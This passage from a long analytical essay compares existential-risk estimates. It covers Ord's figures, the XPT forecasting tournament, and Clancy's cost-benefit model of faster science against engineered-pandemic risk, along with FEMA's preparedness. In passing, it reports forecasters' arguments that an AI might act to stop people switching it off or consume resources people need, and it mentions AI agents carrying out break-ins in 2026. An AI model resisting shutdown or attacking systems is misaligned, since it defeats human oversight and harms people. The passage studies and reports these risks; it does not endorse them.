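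But the act sets no date for the annex itself, so the later deadlines never take effect if nobody writes it. Neither the department nor FEMA appears to have announced an annex or an exercise, though agencies do not publish every plan.

FEMA has also been in upheaval. On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). GAO, Congress's audit office, added FEMA's disaster workforce to its list of high-risk problems in February 2025, and more staff left that year under voluntary reduction programmes. In late September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memo that essentially redefined "emergency management", according to Gardner's *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (2026).

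A council that Trump appointed to review FEMA wants states and local governments to lead on disasters. KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026) explains that FEMA would focus on standards, coordination and support in catastrophes. A narrower agency might prepare better for the worst cases if it kept enough experienced staff. But states that lead in ordinary disasters would be little help in the situation the act describes, where they can barely function.

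The next assessment is due by December 2033. Pielke would prefer an update every year or two. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI, because the length of the tasks that leading models can complete now doubles every few months.

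## Probability estimates by Toby Ord and by forecasting tournaments

RAND's researchers thought the evidence on AI was too limited to support a probability estimate. Others have made estimates anyway, because nobody can calculate a break-even point without them. The best-known come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament.

### Ord's estimates

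Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His estimates for individual causes are 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. If these four risks are independent, they combine to 13.2%. Most of the remaining risk comes from other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones. Natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute about 1 in 10,000.

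Suppose that climate and nuclear risk vanished entirely. The break-even point is the AI risk x that leaves the total where it was:

1 − x = 0.9 × 0.999 × 0.999

This gives x = 10.2%, so a rise in AI risk from 10% to about that level would cancel the benefit of eliminating both older dangers. Eliminating engineered pandemics would reduce total risk much more, and AI risk would have to reach 13% to cancel that benefit.

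This calculation is far more precise than its inputs. Ord's estimates are best guesses, and he usually rounds them to the nearest factor of ten, so "1 in 10" could mean anything from about 3% to 30%. His estimates for AI and climate change differ by a factor of a hundred, which is enough to support the claim that AI matters more for existential risk, but they are too coarse to show whether AI risk rose by 0.2 percentage points last year.

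These estimates of existential risk also leave out most of the harm that arms control and climate policy were meant to prevent. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe if civilisation eventually recovered.

### The 2024 revision

In February 2024 Ord said that climate risk had gone down, nuclear risk had gone up, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new probabilities because none of his earlier estimates had changed much relative to how coarsely he had rounded them. On his figures, the changes in climate and nuclear risk hardly affect the total risk. Even a doubling of nuclear risk would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

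The case for higher nuclear risk rested on the war in Ukraine, the expected end of New START and the loss of the MacArthur Foundation's money, which Ord says had been about 45% of the field's funding. Ord had kept his original estimate low partly because scientists knew of no way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause extinction. He expected arsenals to grow, perhaps substantially, which makes that reason less reassuring.

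Ord welcomed the speed of the Covid-19 vaccines but thought the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had performed badly. He also thought Britain and the United States had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He was most hopeful about better air filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light, because they work against both known and unknown pathogens, require little effort from the public, and cannot be misused by an attacker.

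Several of Ord's premises about AI are now out of date. In 2020 the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to win by trial and error, and his main scenario involved such an agent pursuing the wrong goal. By 2024 the leading systems were language models. Ord called these "not (inherently) agents" and thought the old scenario no longer applied directly, although he expected people to build agents out of them. People have since done so, and such agents carried out the break-ins of 2026.

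Ord also suggested that because language models learn from human writing, they might level off near human ability, or at least improve more slowly beyond it. METR's measurements of task length show progress speeding up instead. Ord counted President Biden's executive order on AI among the improvements in governance, but the Trump administration has since revoked it.

One of Ord's reasons for optimism still holds. Language models contain a great deal of information about human values, unlike the game-playing systems, which had none, so the remaining problem is to make AI act on those values. But by his reasoning, the return of agents and the pace of progress would probably raise his estimate of the risk from AI.

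### The 2022 tournament

Ord's figures are one person's judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts between June and October 2022. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to similar answers.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later joined mixed teams. In the last stage, they also read another team's arguments before settling on their final forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

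Paying people for accurate forecasts of extinction is difficult because nobody would survive to collect the prize, and even for lesser disasters the answer may be decades away. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gives a forecast, also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and earns more for predicting them well. The XPT used this method for forecasts beyond 2030, along with prizes for good written arguments. Its weakness is that predicting other people's forecasts helps only if those forecasts are roughly right.

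The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians for AI. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives the medians for nuclear war, and its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the totals. Williams reports the pathogen figures, which the institute collected in a separate survey because it feared that open discussion would spread dangerous ideas.

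| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ord (existential, by 2120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
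| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Extinction from natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

The experts in each row are specialists in that danger, but the totals cover all the experts. About 30 people answered as AI experts, 13 as nuclear experts and only seven as experts on biological risk. The climate questions covered temperatures and clean technology, so there is no comparable figure for a climate catastrophe.

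The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from the named causes add up to about 0.5%, but they put the total risk at 1%. The institute asked about the total separately, so the superforecasters may have been allowing for other causes, or they may not have checked the total against the sum.

### How the balance depends on whom one believes

The tournament's median forecasts show how large the reduction in older risks would need to have been to outweigh the new risks, though the tournament included no question about how dangerous the world would be without that reduction.

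If nuclear war is treated as the old danger, and AI and engineered pathogens as the new ones, the superforecasters' figures imply a 2.9% risk of catastrophe by 2100 from the new dangers and 4% from the old, or 6.8% combined. If arms control and the end of the Cold War cut nuclear risk from 6.8% to 4%, a 41% reduction, total risk is the same as it would have been without either that reduction or the new technology. If they cut nuclear risk by more than 41%, the gain still outweighs the new dangers.

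| Whose figures, and for what | New risks | Nuclear risk now | Break-even nuclear risk without the gains | Cut required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.9% | 4% | 6.8% | 41% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 14.6% | 8% | 21.5% | 63% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.39% | 0.074% | 0.46% | 84% |
| Experts, extinction | 4.0% | 0.55% | 4.5% | 88% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 13.0% | 0.1% | 13.1% | 99% |

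These are rough figures. They assume that the risks are independent, and they combine medians from different people.

It is easy to believe that nuclear risk has fallen by 41% since the worst years of the Cold War, but not that it has fallen by 99%, which would mean that nuclear war once carried a 13% risk of existential catastrophe per century. Someone who trusts the superforecasters and cares about catastrophes can reasonably think that gains in risk management still outweigh the effects of technological disruption, but someone who accepts Ord's numbers can hardly avoid the opposite conclusion.

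Whether the estimates are for catastrophe or extinction matters at least as much as which group made them. For extinction, the experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the required cut, even though the experts' risk estimates are far higher, because both groups consider AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it. For Ord, the ratio is a hundred to one. For catastrophe, the superforecasters consider nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause it.

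### Why the two groups did not converge

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this makes more sense if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where the embarrassment of being proved wrong was far off. It would be puzzling if they had been weighing the evidence impartially. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

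Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that, by 2070, cheap AI could fully replace human labour or would transform the world just as deeply. The median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' figure was still six times as high as the superforecasters', so much of the dispute must be about what such AI would do.

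The sceptics' main argument was that millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would gain little from the enormous effort of finding and killing them. This is a good argument against extinction, but a much weaker one against the death of a tenth of humanity. Participants who gave higher figures replied that an AI might act to stop people from switching it off, or use up resources that people need to survive, and that it would only have to succeed once.

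The two groups disagreed much less about priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the survey after the tournament, and only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. So a person can believe nuclear war is the bigger threat and still think extra money should go to AI safety, if AI safety starts with less money.

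### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The first results are in for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

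Both groups also expected too much of some climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, where the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, a small fraction of either group's forecast. For anyone comparing new dangers with protective measures, these errors point the same way: the disruptive technology came sooner than the forecasters expected, and two of the remedies came later. (Solar power is a large exception.)

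The four AI results may be only limited evidence that the experts were also right about AI risk. The experts gave these results an average probability about 2.5 times as high as the other group did. In a rough calculation, if somebody began with equal trust in both groups and treated the results as a single surprise, since they all reflect the same fast progress, the weight on the experts would rise from 50% to 72%. The weighted estimate of extinction risk from AI would then rise from 1.7% to 2.3%.

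Expecting fast progress is different from knowing whether it will end in disaster. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, which is a reason to prefer group medians to one person's estimate, including Ord's.

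The participants finished before ChatGPT came out. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 commentary *The Extinction Tournament* compares them with users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% over the following year. If the superforecasters had raised theirs by the same factor, it would have gone from about 2% to 5%, slightly above their estimate for nuclear war. But when the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

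### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Repeated surveys are better than a single tournament for finding out whether perceived risk is rising. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one survey, which asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, with separate questions for AI and for any cause. The survey also asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

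The superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than the experts do, although in 2022 they expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. If the superforecasters still gave much lower estimates of AI risk than the experts, it could no longer be because they expected slower progress.

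Surveys of this kind are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a reader found an error in how it presented one question. The question asked people to predict how others would judge the outcome rather than give their own probability.

### What the numbers can bear

Nobody has a track record of predicting events that have never happened. In the nuclear forecasts, some teams started from a base rate of zero, because no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some teams that started from zero used the "rule of three", under which the highest annual rate compatible with n years without an event, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n.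 For 77 years that is 3.9%, and at that rate a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 would be over 95% likely. Because this upper bound is so high, the forecasts depend on judgement about near misses, leaders and nuclear winter.

Waiting until 2100 will not settle which group is more accurate either. The superforecasters' figure implies a 99.6% chance that AI will not have caused extinction by then, and the experts' figure implies 97%. If it has not, a person who began with equal trust in both groups would raise their trust in the superforecasters from 50% to only 50.7%. Reciprocal scoring was supposed to judge forecasters without waiting for outcomes, and the people who scored best did give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters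 scored better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a public survey alongside the tournament, people who gave their answers as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, estimated extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the numbers a question brings to mind, which are 1 to 99 for percentages and lottery-like chances for odds. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of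 a thousand. Until someone tests this, which would be easy, the tournament's smallest probabilities deserve the least trust.

The choice of experts is another source of doubt. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and people who think a danger is negligible seldom study it for a living. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with.

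Superforecasters are a self-selected group too, though, and people may join organisations that study a danger because they have looked at the evidence and found it alarming. The experts were also not more pessimistic about every risk, as they gave natural pathogens a slightly lower chance of causing a catastrophe than the superforecasters did.

Another worry is that the forecasters' answers about biological risks may be inconsistent. The median biology expert expected no biological weapon to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected about 0.2 such attacks. Yet the experts thought engineered pathogens were nearly four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 as the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes to disaster in mind, or that one or both groups had not connected their overall estimates with those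 for particular routes.

These problems affect estimated levels of risk more than comparisons between risks. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biology and nuclear war. If a forecaster overestimates every risk by the same factor, the cut required to break even stays almost the same. It changes a lot if the forecaster overestimates only the risk from AI, which is where the two groups disagreed most.

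### Value judgements and the burden of proof

An estimate of existential risk also depends on a judgment about which futures are worth having. Cremer and Kemp (2021) object in *Democratising Risk* that the usual definitions refer to humanity's "potential" without specifying what it is. Under Bostrom's definition, a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably find it odd to group that future with nuclear annihilation.

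Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether regulation had made the total risk larger or smaller. For example, a law that slows AI for decades might be a danger to someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in transforming itself through technology, but a safeguard to someone who mainly wants people to survive.

Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving open what humanity's potential is. He wants people to make the world safe first and then decide together what to do with it. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can tell when the world is safe without deciding what would count as a loss. They also say his AI estimate relies on a survey of machine learning researchers that was poorly suited to the purpose.

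The first criticism mostly does not apply to the tournament, because whether fewer than 5,000 people are alive does not depend on anyone's values. But the tournament's extinction figures leave out a permanent tyranny, or a world in which AI has taken control but lets people live, both of which Ord would count. So his 10% and the experts' 3% are partly answers to different questions. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep describing Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction, and Astral Codex Ten makes the same mistake when comparing it with the tournament.

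In a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that many of the high estimates rest on surprisingly thin evidence, and that the people who propose them should carry the burden of proof. He also points out that if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 every century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving the next ten centuries and could expect to last about five. Preventing extinction now would then save a fairly short future, which weakens the argument that doing so has astronomical value.

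Ord can avoid that consequence because he does not expect the risk to stay so high. He hopes for a state of "existential security", in which institutions and treaties keep the risk permanently low. But this is a further prediction, and Thorstad thinks it needs its own evidence.

The balance depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If AI and engineered pandemics each carried only the 0.1% risk that Ord gives nuclear war, a two-thirds cut in nuclear risk would have been enough to offset them, instead of a 99% cut. Defenders of the higher estimates can fairly reply that low estimates need evidence too, and that a technology's lack of history supports 0.1% no more than 10%. If so, neither side can win by pointing to the other's lack of proof. Even a large tournament may do little to resolve this. Astral Codex Ten's author had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and found no good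 reason to dismiss the tournament's much lower forecasts, but lowered the estimate only to between 20% and 25%.

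## Matt Clancy's cost-benefit analysis of science and biological risk

The tournament's forecasts quantified the dangers of technology but not its benefits. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy used them to examine whether faster science does more good than harm if it also lets small groups engineer deadlier viruses. He published a first version in December 2023, while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He led a programme there that funds ways to make science more productive, so he had a practical reason to ask the question and some stake in the answer.

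Clancy counts higher incomes and longer lives as gains, so science can pass his test while making a catastrophe more likely.

### Pausing science for a year

The thought experiment comes from the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who valued research by imagining a year without it. Clancy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that hardly anyone would notice at first. He assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. After those 74 years, everyone would be slightly poorer and less healthy than if the research had continued.

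The pause would also do some good by shortening the time people spend in danger. Clancy supposes that science will at some point start a "time of perils", in which engineered epidemics add d to the yearly chance of dying. A year without science delays the start by a year. It doesn't delay the end, which comes only when the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, for example because AI transforms the economy.

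Clancy introduces the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the perils begin. An extra year of science exposes the child to the risk d, and if the child dies, the grandchild never lives either, so the cost is 2d lifetimes. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit. The grandchild's lifetime wellbeing rises by 0.125% from higher income and 0.261% from longer life, which gives a break-even point of

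d* = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 = 0.193%

If the parent also cares about great-grandchildren, d* rises to 0.26%, because two of the three generations now benefit.

For the income figure, Clancy assumes that a year without science would eventually eliminate a quarter of one year's technological growth. He bases this partly on patents, 26% of which cited a scientific paper in 2018. He attributes about 56% of the gains in life expectancy to science, which is more of a guess. He thinks each benefit is probably between half and twice his estimate.

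### From forecasts to a yearly death rate

Forecasters in the tournament estimated how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Clancy first raised these estimates slightly, to allow for the chance that AI or some other disaster ends the present world before an epidemic can happen. He then looked for yearly risks that fit the estimates for all three dates, with a jump when the perils begin in about 2037 or 2038. He also assumed that epidemics that kill 1–10% of people kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20%.

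| Yearly chance during the perils | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic that kills 1–10% of people | 0.07% | 0.49% |
| Epidemic that kills more than 10%, but not everyone | 0.0128% | 0.0669% |
| Epidemic that kills everyone | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |
| A given person dies in one of these | 0.0041% | 0.0460% |
| The same chance before the perils | 0.0020% | 0.0075% |
| Added by the perils (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |

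Based on the experts' estimates, the chance of dying is 0.49% × 0.02 + 0.0669% × 0.2 + 0.0228% = 0.0460%. Subtracting the earlier risk of 0.0075% leaves 0.0385%.

These figures are less exact than they look. Forecasters expected risk to rise after 2030, but by much less than their forecasts differed from one another, so Clancy calls the rise weak evidence that a time of perils is coming at all. Nearly three-fifths of the experts' d comes from the chance that everybody dies, and the estimate of that chance relies on a survey that only seven biology experts answered.

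### The equation and its results

Clancy measures wellbeing in units. A healthy year at today's average income is worth 2 units, and higher income adds its natural logarithm. On this scale, saving one year of life is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year. The gain from a year of science, compared with a pause, is

V = −d·n·Δ + N·L′·(G − g)/(1 − d) + N·U·[L − L′/(1 − d)] + N·G·[L² − L′²/(1 − d)]

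| Symbol | Meaning | Value (if d = 0, where it depends on d) |
|---|---|---|
| V | Wellbeing gained from one year of science | |
| d | Extra yearly chance of dying during the perils | From the forecasts |
| n | World population today | 8.05 billion |
| Δ | Expected wellbeing, per person alive today, between the start of the perils (year 15) and the arrival of the benefits (year 74) | 77 units |
| N | Population in year 74, times the chance that past trends still apply | 2.81 billion |
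| U | A person's yearly wellbeing in year 75 | 2.75 units |
| G, g | Yearly income growth from technology, normally and in the year that feels the pause | 1%, 0.75% |
| p | Yearly chance that past trends continue to apply | 98% |
| s, s′ | Yearly population growth, with science and after a pause | 0.6%, 0.5967% |
| L, L′ | Expected future years of life per person alive in year 74, with science and after a pause | 69.8, 69.7 |

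L is p(1 + s)(1 − d) / [1 − p(1 + s)(1 − d)], and L′ is the same with s′ in place of s.

The first term in the equation is the loss from entering the perils a year early, before any benefits arrive. The other terms are the gains from higher income, longer lives, and living longer in a richer world. The last two terms can be negative if d is large enough.

To make the result easier to interpret, Clancy divides it by the $357 billion the world spends on science each year and compares it with giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000. With no perils, the income term is 2.81 billion × 69.7 × 0.0025, or about 490 million units, so a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as the gift. Adding the health terms raises this multiple to 331. With the experts' figures, the first term is 0.000385 × 8.05 billion × 76, or 236 million units, which lowers the multiple by 33. With the superforecasters'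 figures, the reduction is only 2.

| | Simple version | More realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Return with no perils | 331 | 69 |
| Return on superforecasters' figures | 326 | 68 |
| Return on experts' figures | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even d | 0.1545% | 0.1315% |

The equation above gives the simple version, in which a missed year of medical progress permanently slows population growth, and people who are never born count as a loss. Clancy prefers a more realistic version, in which 130 million people are born every year whatever happens, medical progress gradually slows, and only early deaths count. In that version, the value of science is about four-fifths lower, but the break-even point barely changes.

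A d of 0.1315% means about 10.6 million extra deaths every year, roughly The Economist's estimate of the world's excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2021. That rate is 63 times the superforecasters' forecast and 3.4 times the experts'. So, excluding extinction, the benefits of science outweigh its harms under both sets of forecasts.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Clancy's EA Forum summary of the earlier version, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, gave a preferred estimate of the return of 220 and a break-even range of 0.2–0.5%. The May 2024 revision cut the return to between 60 and 70 and the break-even range to 0.13–0.15%. His conclusion did not change, but the experts' forecast is now much closer to the break-even range.

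### When extinction is included

Extinction also destroys whatever would have come after the present era, so Clancy subtracts another term:

V − dx · (1 − p) / [1 − p(1 − dx)] · F

Here dx is the yearly chance of extinction during the perils, and F is the total wellbeing people would enjoy after past trends stop applying. Nobody knows F, so he calculates how large it must be to cancel the benefits. He measures it in years of the world's present wellbeing, each equal to 16 billion units (8 billion people times 2 units each).

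| Step | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Return on science, realistic version | 68 | 48 |
| Convert to units of wellbeing (× 357 billion ÷ 50,000) | 486 million | 343 million |
| Divide by 16 billion | 0.0303 years | 0.0214 years |
| Yearly extinction risk dx | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Multiply by [1 − p(1 − dx)] / [dx(1 − p)] | 625,049 | 4,423 |
| Break-even value of the future | About 19,000 years | About 95 years |

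On the superforecasters' figures, a year of science brings benefits worth 11 days of everything the world now enjoys and carries a 1 in 625,000 risk of losing the future. On the experts' figures, the benefits are worth 8 days and the risk is about 1 in 4,400. If the experts' figures are right, anyone who expects humanity to have more than 95 good years ahead should prefer the pause, and many people would expect that.

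Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right. One of his reasons is that the participants most worried about AI also gave natural disasters such as asteroid impacts 14 times the probability that the least worried did, which suggests that they are generally pessimistic. He also cites a 2014 study in which experts forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, and apparently one attack happened. This is very weak evidence, because if the expected number were 2.75, there would still be one attack or none about a quarter of the time. The superforecasters' extinction figure is also among the smallest in the tournament, and the wording of a question can matter most when probabilities are very small.

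Clancy gives the experts a 1 in 4 chance of being right. Even if they are, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and a 50% chance that faster science would bring countermeasures sooner. That leaves a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

But even a 6% chance can make the expected harm from science exceed its expected benefit. If science had no effect on extinction in the other 94% of cases, the two would be equal once the future was worth about 2,000 years of present wellbeing. Clancy accepts this possibility but declines to do the calculation, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. That worry is reasonable, but his estimate of the benefits also depends on what happens more than 74 years from now.

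### Discounting and the value of future people

Economists usually apply a yearly discount rate, which gives later benefits less weight. Clancy's 2% rate is his estimate of the yearly chance that the world changes too much for anyone to predict what a policy will do. He does not think that people born later matter less. Most of the rate, 1.6 percentage points, is the chance that AI transforms society. He took that figure from a panel whose members estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%.

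At a 2% discount rate, benefits that arrive after 74 years count for 22% of their full value, while deaths at the start of the perils, after 15 years, count for 74%. A higher rate therefore makes science look worse. Raising the rate to 3% in the simple version cuts the return without perils from 331 to about 54, and the break-even d from 0.1545% to about 0.064%, which is less than twice the experts' figure. At rates below about 0.6%, the simple version has no finite answer, because the population grows faster than future wellbeing is discounted.

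With extinction the effect is reversed, since a lower rate makes the future more valuable and the pause more attractive. If the population stays constant and income grows by 1% a year, a future discounted at a rate r is worth

1/r + 0.005(1 − r)/r²

years of present wellbeing. At 2%, that is 50 + 12, or 62 years.

| Discount rate on the future | Value of the future | Better choice, superforecasters' figures | Better choice, experts' figures |
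|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Clancy's rate for the present era) | 62 years | Science | Science |
| 1.1% (US government guidance of 2023 for the longest run) | 132 years | Science | Pause |
| 0.2% (an earlier Open Philanthropy report) | 1,750 years | Science | Pause |
| 0.05% | 22,000 years | Pause | Pause |

With the experts' figures, whether a pause is better depends on which discount rate is chosen from the range that officials and economists use. A pause is better with the superforecasters' figures only if the discount rate is very close to zero.

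One reader of *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* objected that this kind of discounting implies people 10,000 years ago should have given up all of present civilisation for a slightly better meal. Another replied that nobody then faced that choice or could have known its effects. That reply works well for most policies, since nobody can tell how a research grant will affect incomes in the year 3000, but not for extinction, whose effect on the year 3000 is easy to predict.

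Clancy's method partly avoids the objection because the 2% rate does not apply to F. Readers can choose their own F, but the result then depends almost entirely on that choice. If humanity settles space and grows to 1,000 times its present population, 19 years of that future would reach the superforecasters' break-even point. This assumes that a thousand times as many people are a thousand times as valuable. One commenter pointed out that few philosophers or members of the public hold this view.

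### Can policy separate safe science from dangerous science?

Clancy treats science as a whole because many policies that speed it up, such as easier immigration for skilled workers, cannot be limited to safe fields. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that any separation of useful from harmful subjects would probably break down within a decade. He gives a newer example in the 80,000 Hours interview. Video games created demand for chips that do many calculations at once, and those chips, together with the text people had put online, made large language models possible.

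This is a good argument against trying to steer all of science, but a much weaker one against restricting a few dangerous projects. Suppose a rule delayed the perils by a year, as a full pause would, but gave up only a tenth of the benefits. The break-even d would fall to about 0.013%, a third of the experts' figure, so the rule would be worth having if the experts are right. If it gave up only 1%, it would be worth having even on the superforecasters' figures. A ban on building mirror cells might sacrifice as little as that, although it would delay only one of the dangers.

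Clancy recommends using separate policies to speed up science and to reduce risk. He allows for exceptions such as gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities to study them. The separate approach works as long as safety policy can repair more harm than faster science causes. One EA Forum reader thought it might fail for AI, which could cause more harm than a separate safety programme could undo.

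### What a year's delay is worth

In the basic model, nobody uses the extra year to prepare, which leaves out much of the reason for wanting a delay. The perils have a 2% chance of ending each year, so they last 50 years on average, and a permanent 2% cut in the yearly extinction risk does as much good as a one-year delay. If governments used the year to make DNA screening compulsory, and that permanently cut the risk by 10%, the pause would prevent about six times as much extinction risk as the delay alone.

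Scientists also produce safeguards, and a pause would delay those too. Clancy notes that roughly one in every 20 to 25 new papers in 2020 concerned Covid-19. The experts' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of a large engineered epidemic will fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% after 2050, if the world is otherwise much as it is now. If faster science brought the end of the perils forward as much as the beginning, they would last no longer than before, and most of the case for a pause would disappear.

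Ordinary scientific progress is probably too slow to offset the danger in any other way. Clancy estimates that a typical year of science lowers people's risk of death by about 0.26%. If a year of science lowered extinction risk by the same proportion, it would offset only about an eighth of the harm from entering the time of perils a year early.

### Leaving out AI

The model covers only biology. Clancy left out the risk from AI because companies rather than universities drive AI research, so better scientific institutions would do little to speed it up. But the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 0.005% a year, which is 30 times their figure for engineered pathogens. If faster science brought this risk forward too, the break-even value of the future would fall from 19,000 years to about 600.

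That calculation treats AI as a state risk. If AI is mainly a transition risk, bringing it forward by a year would add danger only by leaving less time to prepare.

### How AI progress since 2023 changes the inputs

AI has advanced quickly since Clancy chose the 2% rate, as METR's measurements of task length show. If the yearly chance that AI or something else overturns past trends is now 5%, the chance of this happening by 2043 is 64%, and the simple version's break-even d falls to about 0.014%. That is well below the experts' 0.0385%, so science would fail the test on their figures even without counting the value of the future beyond the present era. It would still pass on the superforecasters' figures.

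The benefits shrink so much because they take 74 years to arrive. With a 5% chance each year that past trends stop applying, there is only a 2% chance that they still hold by then. But AI could help turn discoveries into products faster, and if the lag fell to 30 years, the break-even d would rise again to almost 0.1%. So whether AI progress strengthens or weakens the case for faster science depends largely on how quickly the benefits reach people, and nobody has measured this for the newest AI models.

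AI progress also makes it more likely that a pause would come too late. An attacker may need only discoveries that are already published and AI that helps people use them. In that case, a pause in university science would sacrifice its benefits without delaying the perils. Clancy finds that science then has a positive return however large d is (short of certain death). The o3 model's score on the virology test is some evidence for this view, though Active Site's laboratory trial is evidence against it.

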